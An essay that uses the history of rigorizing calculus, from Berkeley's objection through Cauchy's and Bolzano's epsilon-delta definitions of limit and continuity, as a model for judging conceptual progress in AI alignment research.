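# Recognizing Conceptual Progress in a Pre-Paradigmatic Field: Lessons from the Rigorization of Analysis

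## What counts as resolving a confusion

Mathematical analysis studies rates of change, infinite sums and limits. Its methods worked long before anyone could say what they meant. Eighteenth-century mathematicians computed the paths of planets with "infinitely small" quantities, which they treated as nonzero in one line of a calculation and as zero in the next. Between about 1730 and 1880, they and their successors replaced such loose language with exact definitions, one concept at a time. Historians call this the rigorization of analysis.

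AI alignment, a much younger field, aims to keep what capable AI systems pursue and do compatible with human values. Alignment researchers use words such as "optimization", "goal" and "agent" every day without agreed definitions, and some of them have looked to the rigorization of analysis as a model for developing better definitions.

Researchers who share no concepts also share no way to tell whether their concepts are improving. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, finds this problem in the history of AI. The workshop proposal that gave the field its name left "intelligence" undefined, so each research programme picked some capability to stand for it, such as reasoning or the use of language. Each then judged progress by its own standard, and when machines succeeded at a task, people tended to stop counting that task as intelligence. The same could happen with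 a new definition of "goal". Its inventors could count it as an advance, while nobody outside their group would have clear grounds to agree or disagree.

### Fields without an agreed standard

The usual name for this condition comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that a mature science rests on paradigms, pieces of solved work that a whole community accepts as models for further work. Before a field has its first paradigm, it has only schools. In the early 1700s, for example, there were almost as many views of the nature of electricity as there were important experimenters. Some took attraction to be the basic phenomenon, explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off the study of conduction. Others pictured electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, which explained conduction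 but made attraction and repulsion hard to explain. Most of them read one another's work, but this did little to resolve their differences. People at this stage argue about methods, about which problems matter and about what would count as solving one. Kuhn wrote that these debates "serve rather to define schools than to produce agreement". The electricians stopped arguing about fundamentals only when Benjamin Franklin's theory explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, and accounted about equally well for nearly all the other electrical effects they knew.

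Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (roughly, the mathematical theory of what an agent is), gives the standard reason in *Pre-paradigmatic*. The field has no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, although people broadly agree on which phenomena need explaining. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also describes predictions of when AI will match human abilities in general as pre-paradigmatic, because forecasters do not agree on what would count as evidence. Some alignment researchers reject the label because they think parts of the field have recognizable paradigms, though not good ones.

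Kuhn's scheme also fits the mathematical side of the comparison badly. He left mathematics out of it because its first firm paradigms date from prehistory. Eighteenth-century analysts agreed on their problems and usually on the answers, but they lacked a clear account of what their words meant. In *empirical vs mathematical joints of nature*, Alex and Elizabeth doubt that it is clear what a paradigm would be in agent foundations, which seems to them more like mathematics than science. So the history of analysis can show how people who already had working methods came to recognize that a concept had improved, but not how a field gets its first paradigm.

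Kuhn offers limited help with that. He held that no rules settle how to weigh one set of solved puzzles against another, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he therefore seemed to many philosophers to be calling science irrational. He did think science progresses, and he measured progress by the number and importance of the puzzles scientists can solve. But this measure requires a community that agrees on what its puzzles are.

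People can disagree about a word without being confused. Kuhn tells of an investigator who asked a physicist and a chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because the atom behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases. The physicist said no, because it shows no molecular spectrum. Each used a test that the other could have run, and a second word would have ended the dispute. Alignment researchers who disagree over whether an AI system has goals often cannot name such a test. They also seldom check one another's results independently. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an external audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim, though nine seriously discussed their own limitations. With ten papers and a single coder, this is only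 a rough indication, but it suggests that alignment researchers cannot yet rely on outside checks to tell good concepts from bad ones.

### Deconfusion

In 2018 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, named the work of fixing concepts "deconfusion". He wrote in a post about MIRI's research that it lets people think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

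His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and about subtracting infinity from both sides, which gives 8 = 0. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as stuck. At twenty he no longer got stuck, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and other later mathematicians had worked hard to develop.

Cantor treated two collections as equal in size when their members can be paired off with none left over. If eight people join the front of an endless queue, everybody else moves back eight places, but the people can still be paired off with the places 1, 2, 3 and so on, so 8 plus infinity is infinity. The argument that 8 = 0 fails when it subtracts infinity from both sides, because "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer. Taking all the whole numbers away from 1, 2, 3, … leaves nothing, while taking away only those from 9 upward,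 an equally large collection, leaves eight.

Soares stresses that a person can acquire this clarity without being Cantor. He makes the same point about physics, where Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams on electromagnetism and James Clerk Maxwell later put their content into a few equations that anyone with the training could use. A footnote lists further models, including "Cauchy's overhaul of real analysis", the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy's work in the 1820s. Soares admits that in his own field, he would need to be careful to avoid talking nonsense if someone pushed him to explain what he meant by "optimization" or "aiming". He took this as a sign that he was still confused.

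Although the post was partly meant to recruit engineers to a research programme that MIRI largely gave up in 2020, Soares acknowledged in it that, for the moment, people had to discern the deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. His main example was logical induction, a MIRI theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The researchers could not write down any such theory a few years earlier, so this was a real change, and one that outsiders can inspect. The further claim that the researchers had become less confused about reasoning rests more on their own report, and people also feel less confused when they have merely learned a new word.

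Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a background in the theory of distributed computing, tried in 2021 to make deconfusion easier to check. He started by listing symptoms of confusion. Confused people contradict themselves from one occasion to the next because they follow different intuitions at different times. They may have many intuitions about a concept but nothing that unites them, or intuitions that cover only a few of the cases the concept is meant for. They switch between two meanings of a word in the middle of an argument without noticing. When they disagree with someone, the two never identify the source of their disagreement. Sometimes the whole vocabulary seems to divide the subject in the wrong places. Shimi deliberately left out ordinary ignorance, because a student who has not yet worked through the textbook needs time and study rather than a new concept.

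Shimi checks a proposed definition for accuracy and usefulness. A definition is accurate if it fits the intuitions people started with, and useful if it helps with the application, meaning whatever purpose made somebody want the definition, even mere curiosity. He also remarks that writing down a formal definition is easy, and that the hard part is arguing that it captures the concept.

### Explication and relabelling

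Philosophers already knew of both checks. In 1950 Rudolf Carnap described explication, the replacement of an inexact concept by an exact one, and gave four requirements for the new concept: similarity to the old one, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. A concept is fruitful, in his sense, if people can use it to state many general laws or theorems. His example is the word "fish", which in everyday speech once covered more or less anything that swam in the sea, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with one Carnap labels *Piscis*, roughly the cold-blooded vertebrates with gills and fins. The new concept matches the old usage rather poorly, but zoologists can state many general truths about how such animals breathe, breed and are built, and hardly any about things that swim in the sea.

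Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that a new concept's similarity to the old one conflicts with its fruitfulness. If the two matched exactly, nobody would learn anything from the new one. If the new one differs too much, it is a concept of something else, and P. F. Strawson's complaint that Carnap changes the subject is fair. They call this the paradox of adequate formalization. Carnap avoided this by requiring only rough similarity and ranking fruitfulness above it. A referee suggested that this is an ordinary trade-off, but Dutilh Novaes and Reck kept the word "paradox" because some similarity always has to remain. Either way, a bad fit with intuition doesn't by itself show that a definition has failed, because the misfit may be what teaches us something new.

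Exactness matters less than it seems to. Dutilh Novaes and Reck hold that it is worth having when it is fruitful, and they illustrate this with simple statistical formulas. In one typical study from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review, trained counsellors predicted first-year students' grades using long interviews, school records, several aptitude tests and a personal statement. A formula that used only school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. The students' grades at the end of the year showed how well the formula worked, so it didn't need to resemble a counsellor's idea of a promising student. A definition of "goal" usually can't be checked against an outcome in this way, and its exactness can then impress people who have no means of finding out whether it is useful.

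Relabelling means replacing a confused term with a new word or symbol while the same questions stay unanswerable and the same errors stay possible. Suppose a doctor tells a man with a sore back that he has lumbago, an old medical word for pain in the lower back. The man may feel better informed, but he still doesn't know what to avoid, how long the pain will last or why it hurts down one leg, and he is as likely as before to spend money on a useless cure. Suppose instead that the doctor finds a damaged disc pressing on a nerve. That explains the pain in his leg and why last month's massage failed, and it gives him things to predict and to try. Both diagnoses give him a technical term, so the difference shows only in what he can do afterwards. The history of analysis supplies at least six signs of this kind of difference.

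### The mathematics behind the cases

A function is a rule that assigns exactly one output number to every input number. The rule "square it" assigns 9 to 3, and mathematicians write it f(x) = x². Plotting each output above its input gives the function's graph, which for this rule is a U-shaped curve.

The derivative of a function is its rate of change at a single point. A dropped stone falls about 5t² metres in t seconds. To find its speed at exactly one second, take the average speed over a short time h just afterwards, which is the distance covered divided by h:

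(5(1 + h)² − 5) / h = (10h + 5h²) / h = 10 + 5h

For h = 0.1 the average speed is 10.5 metres per second, and for h = 0.001 it is 10.005. The speed at one second is 10. The same steps applied to x² give 2x + h, so its derivative is 2x, which is also the steepness of the U-shaped curve at x. The calculation is awkward because dividing by h requires h to be nonzero, yet the answer 10 comes from dropping 5h as if h were zero. Setting h = 0 at the start gives 0/0, which is meaningless.

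An infinite series is a sum with no last term, such as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … . No one can carry out infinitely many additions, so mathematicians look at the running totals, here 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. After N terms the total is 1/2ᴺ short of 1. This gap is smaller than any positive number we choose, if N is large enough, and in that sense the series adds up to 1. Other series have no sum in this sense. The running totals of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … alternate between 1 and 0, and those of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually exceed any number, even though the terms shrink toward zero.

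The terms of a series can be functions too. For any x from 0 up to but not including 1, the series 1 + x + x² + x³ + … adds up to 1/(1 − x). Getting within 0.01 of that sum takes 8 terms for x = 0.5, 66 for x = 0.9, and 917 for x = 0.99.

So for every x there is a number of terms N that brings the error below 0.01, but no single N does so for every x at once. For any N, the first N terms add up to at most N, because each is at most 1. At x = 1 − 1/(2N), the full series sums to 2N, so the error is at least N, which is far more than 0.01.

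The two claims differ only in the order of their quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is." That order is easy to miss in ordinary prose. "With enough terms, the error is below 0.01 for every x" can express either claim, and for this series only one of them is true.

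## Limits: from vanishing quantities to inequalities

### Berkeley's objection

Eighteenth-century mathematicians differentiated x² in the same way as the distance covered by the falling stone. They divided its increase by the small increment h, which Newton wrote as o, to get 2x + h. Then they let h "vanish", which left 2x.

In *The Analyst* (1734), the philosopher and clergyman George Berkeley objected to the last step. He addressed the pamphlet to an "infidel mathematician" and wanted to show that people who mocked religion for its mysteries believed in mysteries of their own. He started from the logical rule that if you assume something to reach a result, and later assume the opposite, you must give up whatever depended on the first assumption. Anyone who divides by h assumes that h is not zero, but then lets h vanish and still keeps the 2x, which only the division could supply. Berkeley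 called these vanishing increments "ghosts of departed quantities". If h had been zero from the start, the square would not have grown and there would have been nothing to divide. Berkeley allowed that a symbol might stand for an increment or for nothing, but not for both in the same argument.

Berkeley accepted the answers but held that they could not justify the method, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Still, he felt he owed an explanation of how such bad reasoning kept producing truths. His explanation was that mathematicians make two mistakes that cancel. Suppose we want the tangent to the curve y = x² at x = 1, and look for the distance between x = 1 and the place where the tangent crosses the horizontal axis. We draw a line through the point at x = 1 and another point on the curve, a horizontal distance v further along. By similar triangles, this line crosses the axis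 at a distance of 1/(2 + v) from x = 1, which is about 0.476 for v = 0.1. For the tangent, the distance is 0.5. According to Berkeley, the mathematician treats the line through two points as the tangent, which makes the distance 0.024 too small, and then drops v, which adds the 0.024 back.

The arithmetic is correct, but any two errors that lead to a right answer must cancel, so the cancellation explains something only if we can calculate each error separately. Berkeley could do this for parabolas because Apollonius had found their tangents by geometry some nineteen centuries earlier. For a new curve, nobody could know that the errors cancelled without already knowing the tangent. Berkeley had found exactly where the argument went wrong but still could not explain why the method worked.

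Most mathematicians saw little reason to worry. Grabiner (1983), in *Who Gave You the Epsilon?*, notes that they were usually right, partly because they dealt mostly with well-behaved functions that came from physics, and partly because the best of them had a good sense of which methods to trust. Leonhard Euler's sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is her example. If a polynomial in u has the constant term 1, the reciprocals of its roots add up to minus the coefficient of u. Euler applied this rule to the infinite series

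1 − u/6 + u²/120 − …

which is zero when u is π², 4π², 9π² and so on. The reciprocals of these numbers must then add up to 1/6, and multiplying by π² gives π²/6, or about 1.645, for the sum he wanted. Nothing entitled him to treat a series with no last term as a polynomial. But anyone who doubted the result could add up a thousand terms and land within a thousandth of it.

### Answers in words

Newton had seen the difficulty long before Berkeley wrote. In the *Principia* (1687) he explained that the "ultimate ratio" of two vanishing quantities is their ratio neither before they vanish nor afterwards, but the one with which they vanish. This names the moment that Berkeley found incomprehensible. Newton also gave a better explanation, in which ultimate ratios are limits. The ratios of shrinking quantities approach these limits "nearer than by any given difference", but never go beyond them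 and reach them only when the quantities vanish. As Grabiner points out, most of this can be translated into modern inequalities, but neither Newton nor most of his followers did so. His description suggested the right picture but gave them nothing to calculate with when they had to prove something about limits.

Colin Maclaurin, a Scottish follower of Newton, replied to Berkeley in 1742 with a treatise that rebuilt the calculus on the ancient Greek method of exhaustion, which traps a curved figure between straight-sided ones. *Il problema dell'infinito e l'Exposition élémentaire des principes des calculs supérieurs* (Biacino, 2024) describes the treatise as deep and solid, but so complicated that people praised it more than they read it.

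On the Continent, Jean le Rond d'Alembert wrote the article on limits for the *Encyclopédie*, the French reference work he co-edited. He called one magnitude the limit of another when the second can come within any given distance of the first, however small, without ever passing it. His example is a polygon inscribed in a circle, whose perimeter comes closer to the circumference as the number of sides grows. For a circle of radius 1, a regular polygon with 11 sides has a perimeter within 0.1 of the circumference, and one with 33 sides comes within 0.01, but no number of sides makes the two equal.

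This answers part of Berkeley's objection, because if 2x is only what 2x + h approaches, nobody has to set h equal to zero. But d'Alembert added that the approaching quantity never passes its limit and, strictly speaking, never equals it, and both conditions rule out ordinary cases. For the function f(x) = x, the ratio of the increases is h/h, which is 1 for every h, so it always equals its limit. The running totals of 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 + … are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, which pass back and forth across their limit, 2/3. Mathematicians had been summing such series for decades. *Investigations Into d'Alembert's Definition of Limit* (Ruch, 2022) mentions that people at the time debated whether a quantity could reach or pass its limit, and that d'Alembert used his definition in only one proof. I think this limited use is a more serious failing than the two conditions.

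 When no theorem depends on the wording of a definition, nobody finds out that the wording is wrong.

### The Berlin prize

In 1784 the Berlin Academy offered 50 ducats for a clear and precise theory of what mathematicians call the infinite. Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who directed its mathematical class, almost certainly wrote the announcement. In it, the Academy conceded that an infinite magnitude is a contradiction in terms, although higher geometry used such magnitudes all the time. According to Biacino, the Academy asked entrants to explain how mathematicians had deduced so many true theorems from a contradictory assumption. It also wanted a sure, clear and "truly mathematical" principle to replace the infinite without making research too difficult or too long. The Academy thus set its criteria for success in advance, and an entrant could not meet them with a new definition alone.

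Simon L'Huilier of Geneva won the prize in 1786 with an attempt to develop d'Alembert's sketch into a complete calculus without infinity. He defined a constant as the limit of a variable quantity if the variable is always smaller than the constant, or always larger, and can differ from it by less than any given amount. Biacino points out that this definition does not require the variable to stay close to the constant. The values 1/2, 0, 3/4, 0, 7/8, 0, … are always below 1 and come as near to it as we like, yet they keep returning to 0. L'Huilier had steadily growing or shrinking quantities in mind, and he added that condition to his Latin edition of 1795.

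*Simon Antoine Jean Lhuilier*, a biography in MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics, credits Lhuilier with the notation "lim" and with being the first to allow two-sided limits. But his 1786 definition is still one-sided. Grabiner dates the change to two-sided limits to about 1800, after Lhuilier and the textbook writer Sylvestre Lacroix had worked on series whose terms alternate in sign.

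Although L'Huilier's essay won the Academy's prize, Lagrange immediately found it unsatisfactory, and Grabiner reports that none of the entries satisfied him. L'Huilier had doubts too. In an addition printed with the essay in *Exposition élémentaire des principes des calculs supérieurs*, he wrote that for lack of time he could not expect to have met all the Academy's conditions, and that his first chapter, which defined a limit, needed important changes. He had derived a good deal of the calculus from limits, including Taylor's theorem, which expresses a function as a series of powers. But showing that mathematicians could do without the infinite did not explain why they had done so well with it. Lazare Carnot, a French military engineer who also entered, tried to explain this and, like Berkeley, appealed to errors that compensate for one another. His essay, which he expanded and published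 in 1797, went through many more editions than L'Huilier's.

### Lagrange's reform

Lagrange published his own answer in the same year, in *Théorie des fonctions analytiques*. He wanted to give the calculus the certainty of algebra, and to do so without infinitely small quantities, limits or motion. Take any function f and replace x with x + h. Lagrange held that the result always expands into a series of whole powers of h,

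f(x + h) = f(x) + p·h + q·h² + r·h³ + …

where p, q and r depend on x but not on h. He defined the derivative as p, the coefficient of h, and wrote it f′(x), as students still do. For x² the expansion is x² + 2x·h + h², so the derivative is 2x. Berkeley's objection has nothing to attack here, because nobody has divided by h or made it vanish.

Lagrange tried to prove that the expansion exists. The difference f(x + h) − f(x) is zero when h is zero, so he took it to contain h as a factor. Dividing by h leaves an expression whose value at h = 0 is p. Repeating the step gives q, then r, and so on. He argued that fractional powers such as √h could not occur, because a root has several values and the series would then have more values than the function. He admitted exceptions at isolated points. At x = 0, for instance, the square root of x + h is √h, which is not a series of whole powers of h.

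Unlike d'Alembert, Lagrange went on to prove theorems. He argued that for small enough h, each term of the series outweighs all the later terms together, so that

f(x + h) = f(x) + h·f′(x) + h·V

where V goes to zero with h. He also spelled out what this means. For any number D, however small, we can take h so small that V lies between −D and D. If f′(x) is 3, for example, we can choose D = 1, and f then grows by at least 2h over a short enough step. With inequalities of this kind he proved that a function whose derivative is positive throughout an interval increases there, and he found bounds on the error that we make when we cut off a Taylor series after a given number of terms.

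In the early 1820s Cauchy found a function that defeats the scheme. It is exp(−1/x²), the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −1/x², with the value 0 at x = 0. Near zero it is extraordinarily flat. Its value is about 0.018 at x = 0.5, and at x = 0.1 it is below 10⁻⁴³. In fact it shrinks faster than any power of x, because an exponential outgrows every power. Its derivative at zero is what exp(−1/h²)/h approaches as h shrinks, which is 0. Away from zero, each further derivative is exp(−1/x²) times a polynomial in 1/x, and the exponential factor overwhelms the polynomial, so all the derivatives at zero are 0 as well. The power series at zero is therefore

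0 + 0·x + 0·x² + 0·x³ + …

which adds up to 0 for every x, while the function itself is 0 only at x = 0.

It follows that x² and x² + exp(−1/x²) are different functions with the same power series at zero, so we can't distinguish them by doing algebra on the coefficients. Lagrange's allowance for isolated exceptions doesn't help much. The expansion of √x visibly breaks down, but the expansion of x² + exp(−1/x²) has finite coefficients and converges to the wrong function. To know whether a series adds up to the function it came from, we have to check whether the error after n terms shrinks to zero as n grows, and that is a question about limits, which Lagrange had hoped to avoid.

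In this example, Lagrange's definition still gives the right derivative at zero, but his claim that a function and its power series are interchangeable fails. He had based everything else on that claim. It was at least definite enough for a single function to refute, which is hard to say of Newton's ultimate ratios.

### Cauchy's inequalities

Cauchy's *Cours d'analyse* (1821), a textbook for students at the École Polytechnique in Paris, defines a limit much as d'Alembert had. A fixed value is the limit of a variable when the variable's successive values approach it so as to end up differing from it "by as little as we wish". Cauchy allowed the variable to reach or pass its limit, which d'Alembert had not, but he too gave the definition in words, and he went on using infinitely small quantities alongside it.

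Cauchy departed from his predecessors in his proofs. In his calculus lectures of 1823, he needed to use the fact that f′(x) is the limit of the ratio (f(x + h) − f(x))/h. He took two very small numbers, δ and ε, and chose δ so that whenever h is smaller in size than δ, the ratio lies between f′(x) − ε and f′(x) + ε.

For x² the ratio is 2x + h, which differs from 2x by exactly h, so we can choose δ = ε. No other number works in place of 2x. If someone proposes 2x + 0.1, for example, then once h is smaller in size than 0.05, the ratio is within 0.05 of 2x and therefore more than 0.05 away from the proposed number. The inequalities determine 2x even though h is never zero in any of them, which answers Berkeley's objection. This also explains why earlier mathematicians got the right answer by dropping h. We can make h smaller than any error we choose, so dropping it here gives the same result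 as finding the limit.

In the *Cours*, Cauchy uses inequalities to prove a theorem that assumes very little about the function involved. If f(x + 1) − f(x) tends to a number k as x grows, then f(x)/x also tends to k. In other words, if the length of a walker's steps approaches k, so does the average length of all the steps so far.

To prove it, choose any small positive number ε. Because the differences tend to k, there is a positive number A such that f(x + 1) − f(x) lies between k − ε and k + ε for every x from A onward. Now take n steps of length 1, starting at A. The total change f(A + n) − f(A) is the sum of n differences, each of which lies between k − ε and k + ε, so their average lies there too. Call this average k + α, where α is smaller in size than ε. Then

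f(A + n) = f(A) + n(k + α)

Write x for A + n, so that n = x − A. Dividing by x and subtracting k from both sides gives

f(x)/x − k = (f(A) − kA)/x + α(1 − A/x)

The first term on the right is a fixed number divided by x, so it becomes smaller than ε once x is large enough. The last term is always smaller than ε, because α is smaller than ε and 1 − A/x lies between 0 and 1. So f(x)/x ends up within 2ε of k. Since ε can be as small as we like, f(x)/x tends to k.

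With the steps written out, we can also see that the argument covers only the points A + 1, A + 2, A + 3 and so on. To reach the points in between, we have to let the starting point range over an interval of length 1, and f must stay bounded on that interval. Without this condition the theorem is false. For example, let f(x) be 0 at whole numbers and 1 divided by the fractional part of x elsewhere. Then f(x + 1) − f(x) is always 0, but f(x)/x becomes arbitrarily large just above every whole number. Nobody could have traced this gap in an argument about quantities that "ultimately" agree.

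Historians disagree about how modern this proof is. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal called it the first example of epsilon reasoning and a model of it, but thought it exceptional in Cauchy's work. Katz (2021), in *A two-track tour of Cauchy’s Cours*, denies that it is an example at all, because Cauchy never works out how one small number depends on another, which Katz regards as the trademark of modern arguments. But Cauchy does choose his error before he chooses the point A from which it holds, and the proof depends on that order. He does the same with δ and ε in 1823. Whatever he took an infinitely small quantity to be, he could use the claim that something has a limit as a statement about errors.

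### Where the inequalities came from

Grabiner traces Cauchy's techniques to eighteenth-century work on approximation, where mathematicians regularly asked how far an estimate might be from the truth. D'Alembert had found bounds on the error that remains after a given number of terms, n, of the binomial series, which expands powers such as √(1 + x). Cauchy reversed the problem by choosing an acceptable error first and then looking for an n that achieved it. For the series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, d'Alembert would have asked how much is missing after ten terms (1/1024), while Cauchy would have asked how many terms bring the error below 1/1000 (ten). Cauchy's use of ε probably reflects this origin, since he used the letter elsewhere for "erreur", French for "error".

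Cauchy reversed Lagrange in much the same way. Lagrange had derived the inequality about h·V from the power series and treated it as a useful approximation. Cauchy defined the derivative so that it would satisfy the inequality, and could then reuse Lagrange's proofs with a few improvements. The theorems about increasing functions and error bounds survived, although they were no longer based on power series. Cauchy also returned to Euler's sum and showed directly that the difference between π²/6 and the sum of the first n terms can be made as small as we like by taking n large enough.

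The definition of the integral, which gives the area under a curve, changed in a similar way. Euler and others had approximated the integral by adding up thin rectangles, though they usually defined integration as the reverse of differentiation. In 1820 Siméon Denis Poisson tried to prove that the two methods give the same result. His proof required rectangles of equal width, and he extended it to unequal widths by remarking that the area is the same however we divide it. He was assuming what he had to prove, that the sums approach a single number whichever division is used. Cauchy defined the integral as the limit of the sums, and then had to show that this limit exists for a continuous function.

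Berkeley plays a rather small part in Grabiner's explanation of why this happened when it did. Several leading mathematicians knew his objection and replied to it, but few spent much time on it. She gives more weight to a feeling late in the century that the old methods were running out of new results, to Lagrange's campaigning, and to teaching. Mathematicians who had once lived at royal courts now lectured to engineering students and had to explain what the basic words meant. But wanting rigour would not have been enough without a stock of inequalities to express it in. D'Alembert had both the verbal definition and some of the inequalities but did not connect them.

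### The epsilon-delta definition

Cauchy stated his definitions in words and turned them into inequalities when a proof required it. Karl Weierstrass, who lectured in Berlin in the second half of the century, and his students put the inequalities into the definition itself. In its present form, f(x) has the limit L as x approaches a if

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |f(x) − L| < ε whenever 0 < |x − a| < δ

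The vertical bars mean the size of a number regardless of its sign. This sentence doesn't describe anything as moving, vanishing or "ultimately" reaching a value. The condition 0 < |x − a| excludes x = a, so it doesn't matter what value f has at a, or whether it has one.

Proofs from the definition can be very short. Suppose f(x) has the limit L and g(x) has the limit M. To show that f(x) + g(x) has the limit L + M, we take any ε > 0 and choose one δ that keeps f(x) within ε/2 of L and another that keeps g(x) within ε/2 of M. The smaller δ guarantees both, so it keeps the sum within ε of L + M. A student can check every step without having heard of Newton's ultimate ratios.

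The order of the quantifiers in the epsilon-delta form also shows whether δ may depend on x, which Cauchy's prose had hidden. For the function x³, the ratio of the increases is 3x² + 3xh + h², and its limit is 3x². To keep the error 3xh + h² below 0.01, it is enough to take h smaller than 0.0025 when x = 1, but when x = 100 we need h to be smaller than about 0.00003. δ has to shrink toward 0 as x grows, so no single δ works for the whole number line. Cauchy's sentence of 1823 uses a single δ for every x in the interval, but he did not remark that this is a stronger claim than the existence of a derivative at each point.

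## Continuity: one word for several properties

In everyday speech, a continuous curve is one you can draw without lifting the pen. Eighteenth-century mathematicians gave the word a different meaning, and the definition that replaced theirs in the 1820s only roughly matches the everyday idea.

### Euler's single formula

In 1748 Euler defined a function as an "analytic expression", a formula that combines a variable with constants. The formula could contain roots, logarithms, sines and even infinitely many terms. He called a function continuous if one formula covers all of it, and discontinuous if different stretches need different formulas or if the curve is drawn by hand. By this standard 1/x is continuous, although its graph has two separate branches. The function that equals x for positive x and −x for negative x has a V-shaped graph with no break, but it counts as discontinuous.

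The distinction seemed important because mathematicians of the time believed that if two formulas give the same values on some interval, however short, they give the same values everywhere. *Evolution of the Function Concept* (Kleiner, 1989) calls this belief an "article of faith." It implied that any small piece of a continuous curve determines the rest.

This belief shaped a long dispute over vibrating strings. In 1747 d'Alembert worked out how a stretched string moves after release, and he insisted that a single formula must describe its starting shape. Euler objected that a real string can start in any shape, including one made of different arcs joined together. In 1753 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that every possible shape is a sum of sine waves, one for the basic note and one for each overtone. Euler and d'Alembert both thought this absurd. A sum of such waves is a single formula that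 repeats forever along the line, so if the belief was right, every starting shape would have to repeat too.

Euler already knew of a counterexample. In 1744 he had written to his friend Christian Goldbach that

(π − x)/2 = sin x + (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 + …

At x = 1 both sides are about 1.07, but at x = −1 the left side is about 2.07 and the right side about −1.07. The two formulas agree only between 0 and 2π. Kleiner quotes a historian who thinks Euler may have dismissed such cases as insignificant exceptions.

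In the early nineteenth century Joseph Fourier, who was studying the flow of heat, claimed that a series of sines and cosines can represent any function over a given interval. His proof was loose even for the period, but he calculated the first few terms for many different functions and showed that they fitted well. Some of these functions were discontinuous in Euler's sense, yet a single formula now gave them. According to MacTutor's *The function concept*, Cauchy produced an example in 1844 that needs no infinite series. The V-shaped function that equals x when x is positive or zero and −x when x is negative can be written as √(x²), because the root sign stands for the root that is not negative. For x = −3, √9 is 3.

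Under Euler's definition, the same function was discontinuous when written with two formulas and continuous when written with one, so his word described how a function was written. Cauchy had published a different definition 23 years before he gave this example, so the example shows what was wrong with Euler's idea but doesn't explain why Cauchy had dropped it.

### The definition of Bolzano and Cauchy

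In an 1817 pamphlet, Bernard Bolzano defined a function f as continuous on an interval if, for each x in the interval, the difference f(x + ω) − f(x) "can be made smaller than any given quantity" by taking ω small enough. In the *Cours d'analyse* of 1821, Cauchy required the size of f(x + α) − f(x) to decrease indefinitely with that of α. He restated this as the condition that an infinitely small increase in the variable always produces an infinitely small increase in the function.

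In modern symbols, f is continuous at x if

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |f(x + h) − f(x)| < ε whenever |h| < δ

This is the epsilon-delta form of a limit, with f(x) as the limit. Suppose a letter costs 1 euro to send if it weighs up to 100 grams and 2 euros if it weighs more. This function fails the test at 100 grams for ε = 0.5, because any extra weight, however small, adds 1 euro. The V-shaped function passes everywhere with δ = ε, since its value never changes by more than x does. This is true whether we write the function as one formula or two.

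Historians have argued over who found the definition first. In 1970 Ivor Grattan-Guinness suggested that Cauchy might have taken it from Bolzano's pamphlet, which a Paris library received in 1818. In *Continuity between Cauchy and Bolzano*, Bair, Błaszczyk and colleagues (2020) reply by citing the register of a lecture Cauchy gave on 4 March 1817. In that lecture he taught that the limit of a continuous function is the same function of the limit, which is another way of defining continuity. The earliest trace of Bolzano's pamphlet is in the catalogue of a Leipzig book fair, dated 27 April 1817, nearly eight weeks later. Bolzano had also published a definition in an 1816 book, but nobody has found evidence that the book was available in France.

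Bair and colleagues also deny that the two definitions are essentially the same, because Cauchy's 1821 version uses infinitely small quantities and Bolzano's does not. Still, both definitions test a function by the difference between its values at nearby points, and neither requires a single formula. The two men may not have reached this approach entirely independently, since Grabiner thinks both drew on the same two books by Lagrange.

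### Proving what looks obvious

Bolzano wrote his pamphlet to prove what is now called the intermediate value theorem. If a function is continuous from a to b, negative at a and positive at b, then it is zero somewhere in between. On a graph this looks too obvious to need a proof, because a curve that starts below the axis and ends above it has to cross the axis.

Russ (1981), in *The mathematical works of Bernard Bolzano published between 1804 and 1817*, explains why the picture did not satisfy Bolzano. The theorem concerns quantities of every kind, and a fact about lines in space cannot establish a fact about all of them. Other authors appealed to time and motion, which Bolzano thought equally out of place. Still others took continuity to mean that a function passes through every value between any two of its values, which makes the theorem true by definition. Bolzano answered that continuous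 functions do have this property, but that it could not serve as their definition.

He also needed the theorem for his proof of the binomial theorem, and he argued that Carl Friedrich Gauss had relied on it in two recent proofs that every polynomial splits into factors of the first or second degree. Lagrange had also used the theorem to get from bounds on the error of a Taylor series to a formula for the error. Cauchy's textbook first gives the argument from the picture, then a numerical proof in a note on solving equations.

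As Grabiner describes it, the numerical proof divides the interval from a to b into equal parts and looks for a part at whose ends the function has opposite signs. It then divides that part in the same way, and so on. For x² − 2 between 1 and 2, with ten parts at each stage, this gives

1.4 and 1.5, then 1.41 and 1.42, then 1.414 and 1.415, …

The lower ends never decrease, the upper ends never increase, and the distance between them shrinks to zero, so Cauchy concluded that both approach a common limit. Because the function is continuous, its values at both sets of ends approach its value at that limit. That value cannot be positive, because the function is negative at the lower ends, and it cannot be negative, because the function is positive at the upper ends, so it is zero.

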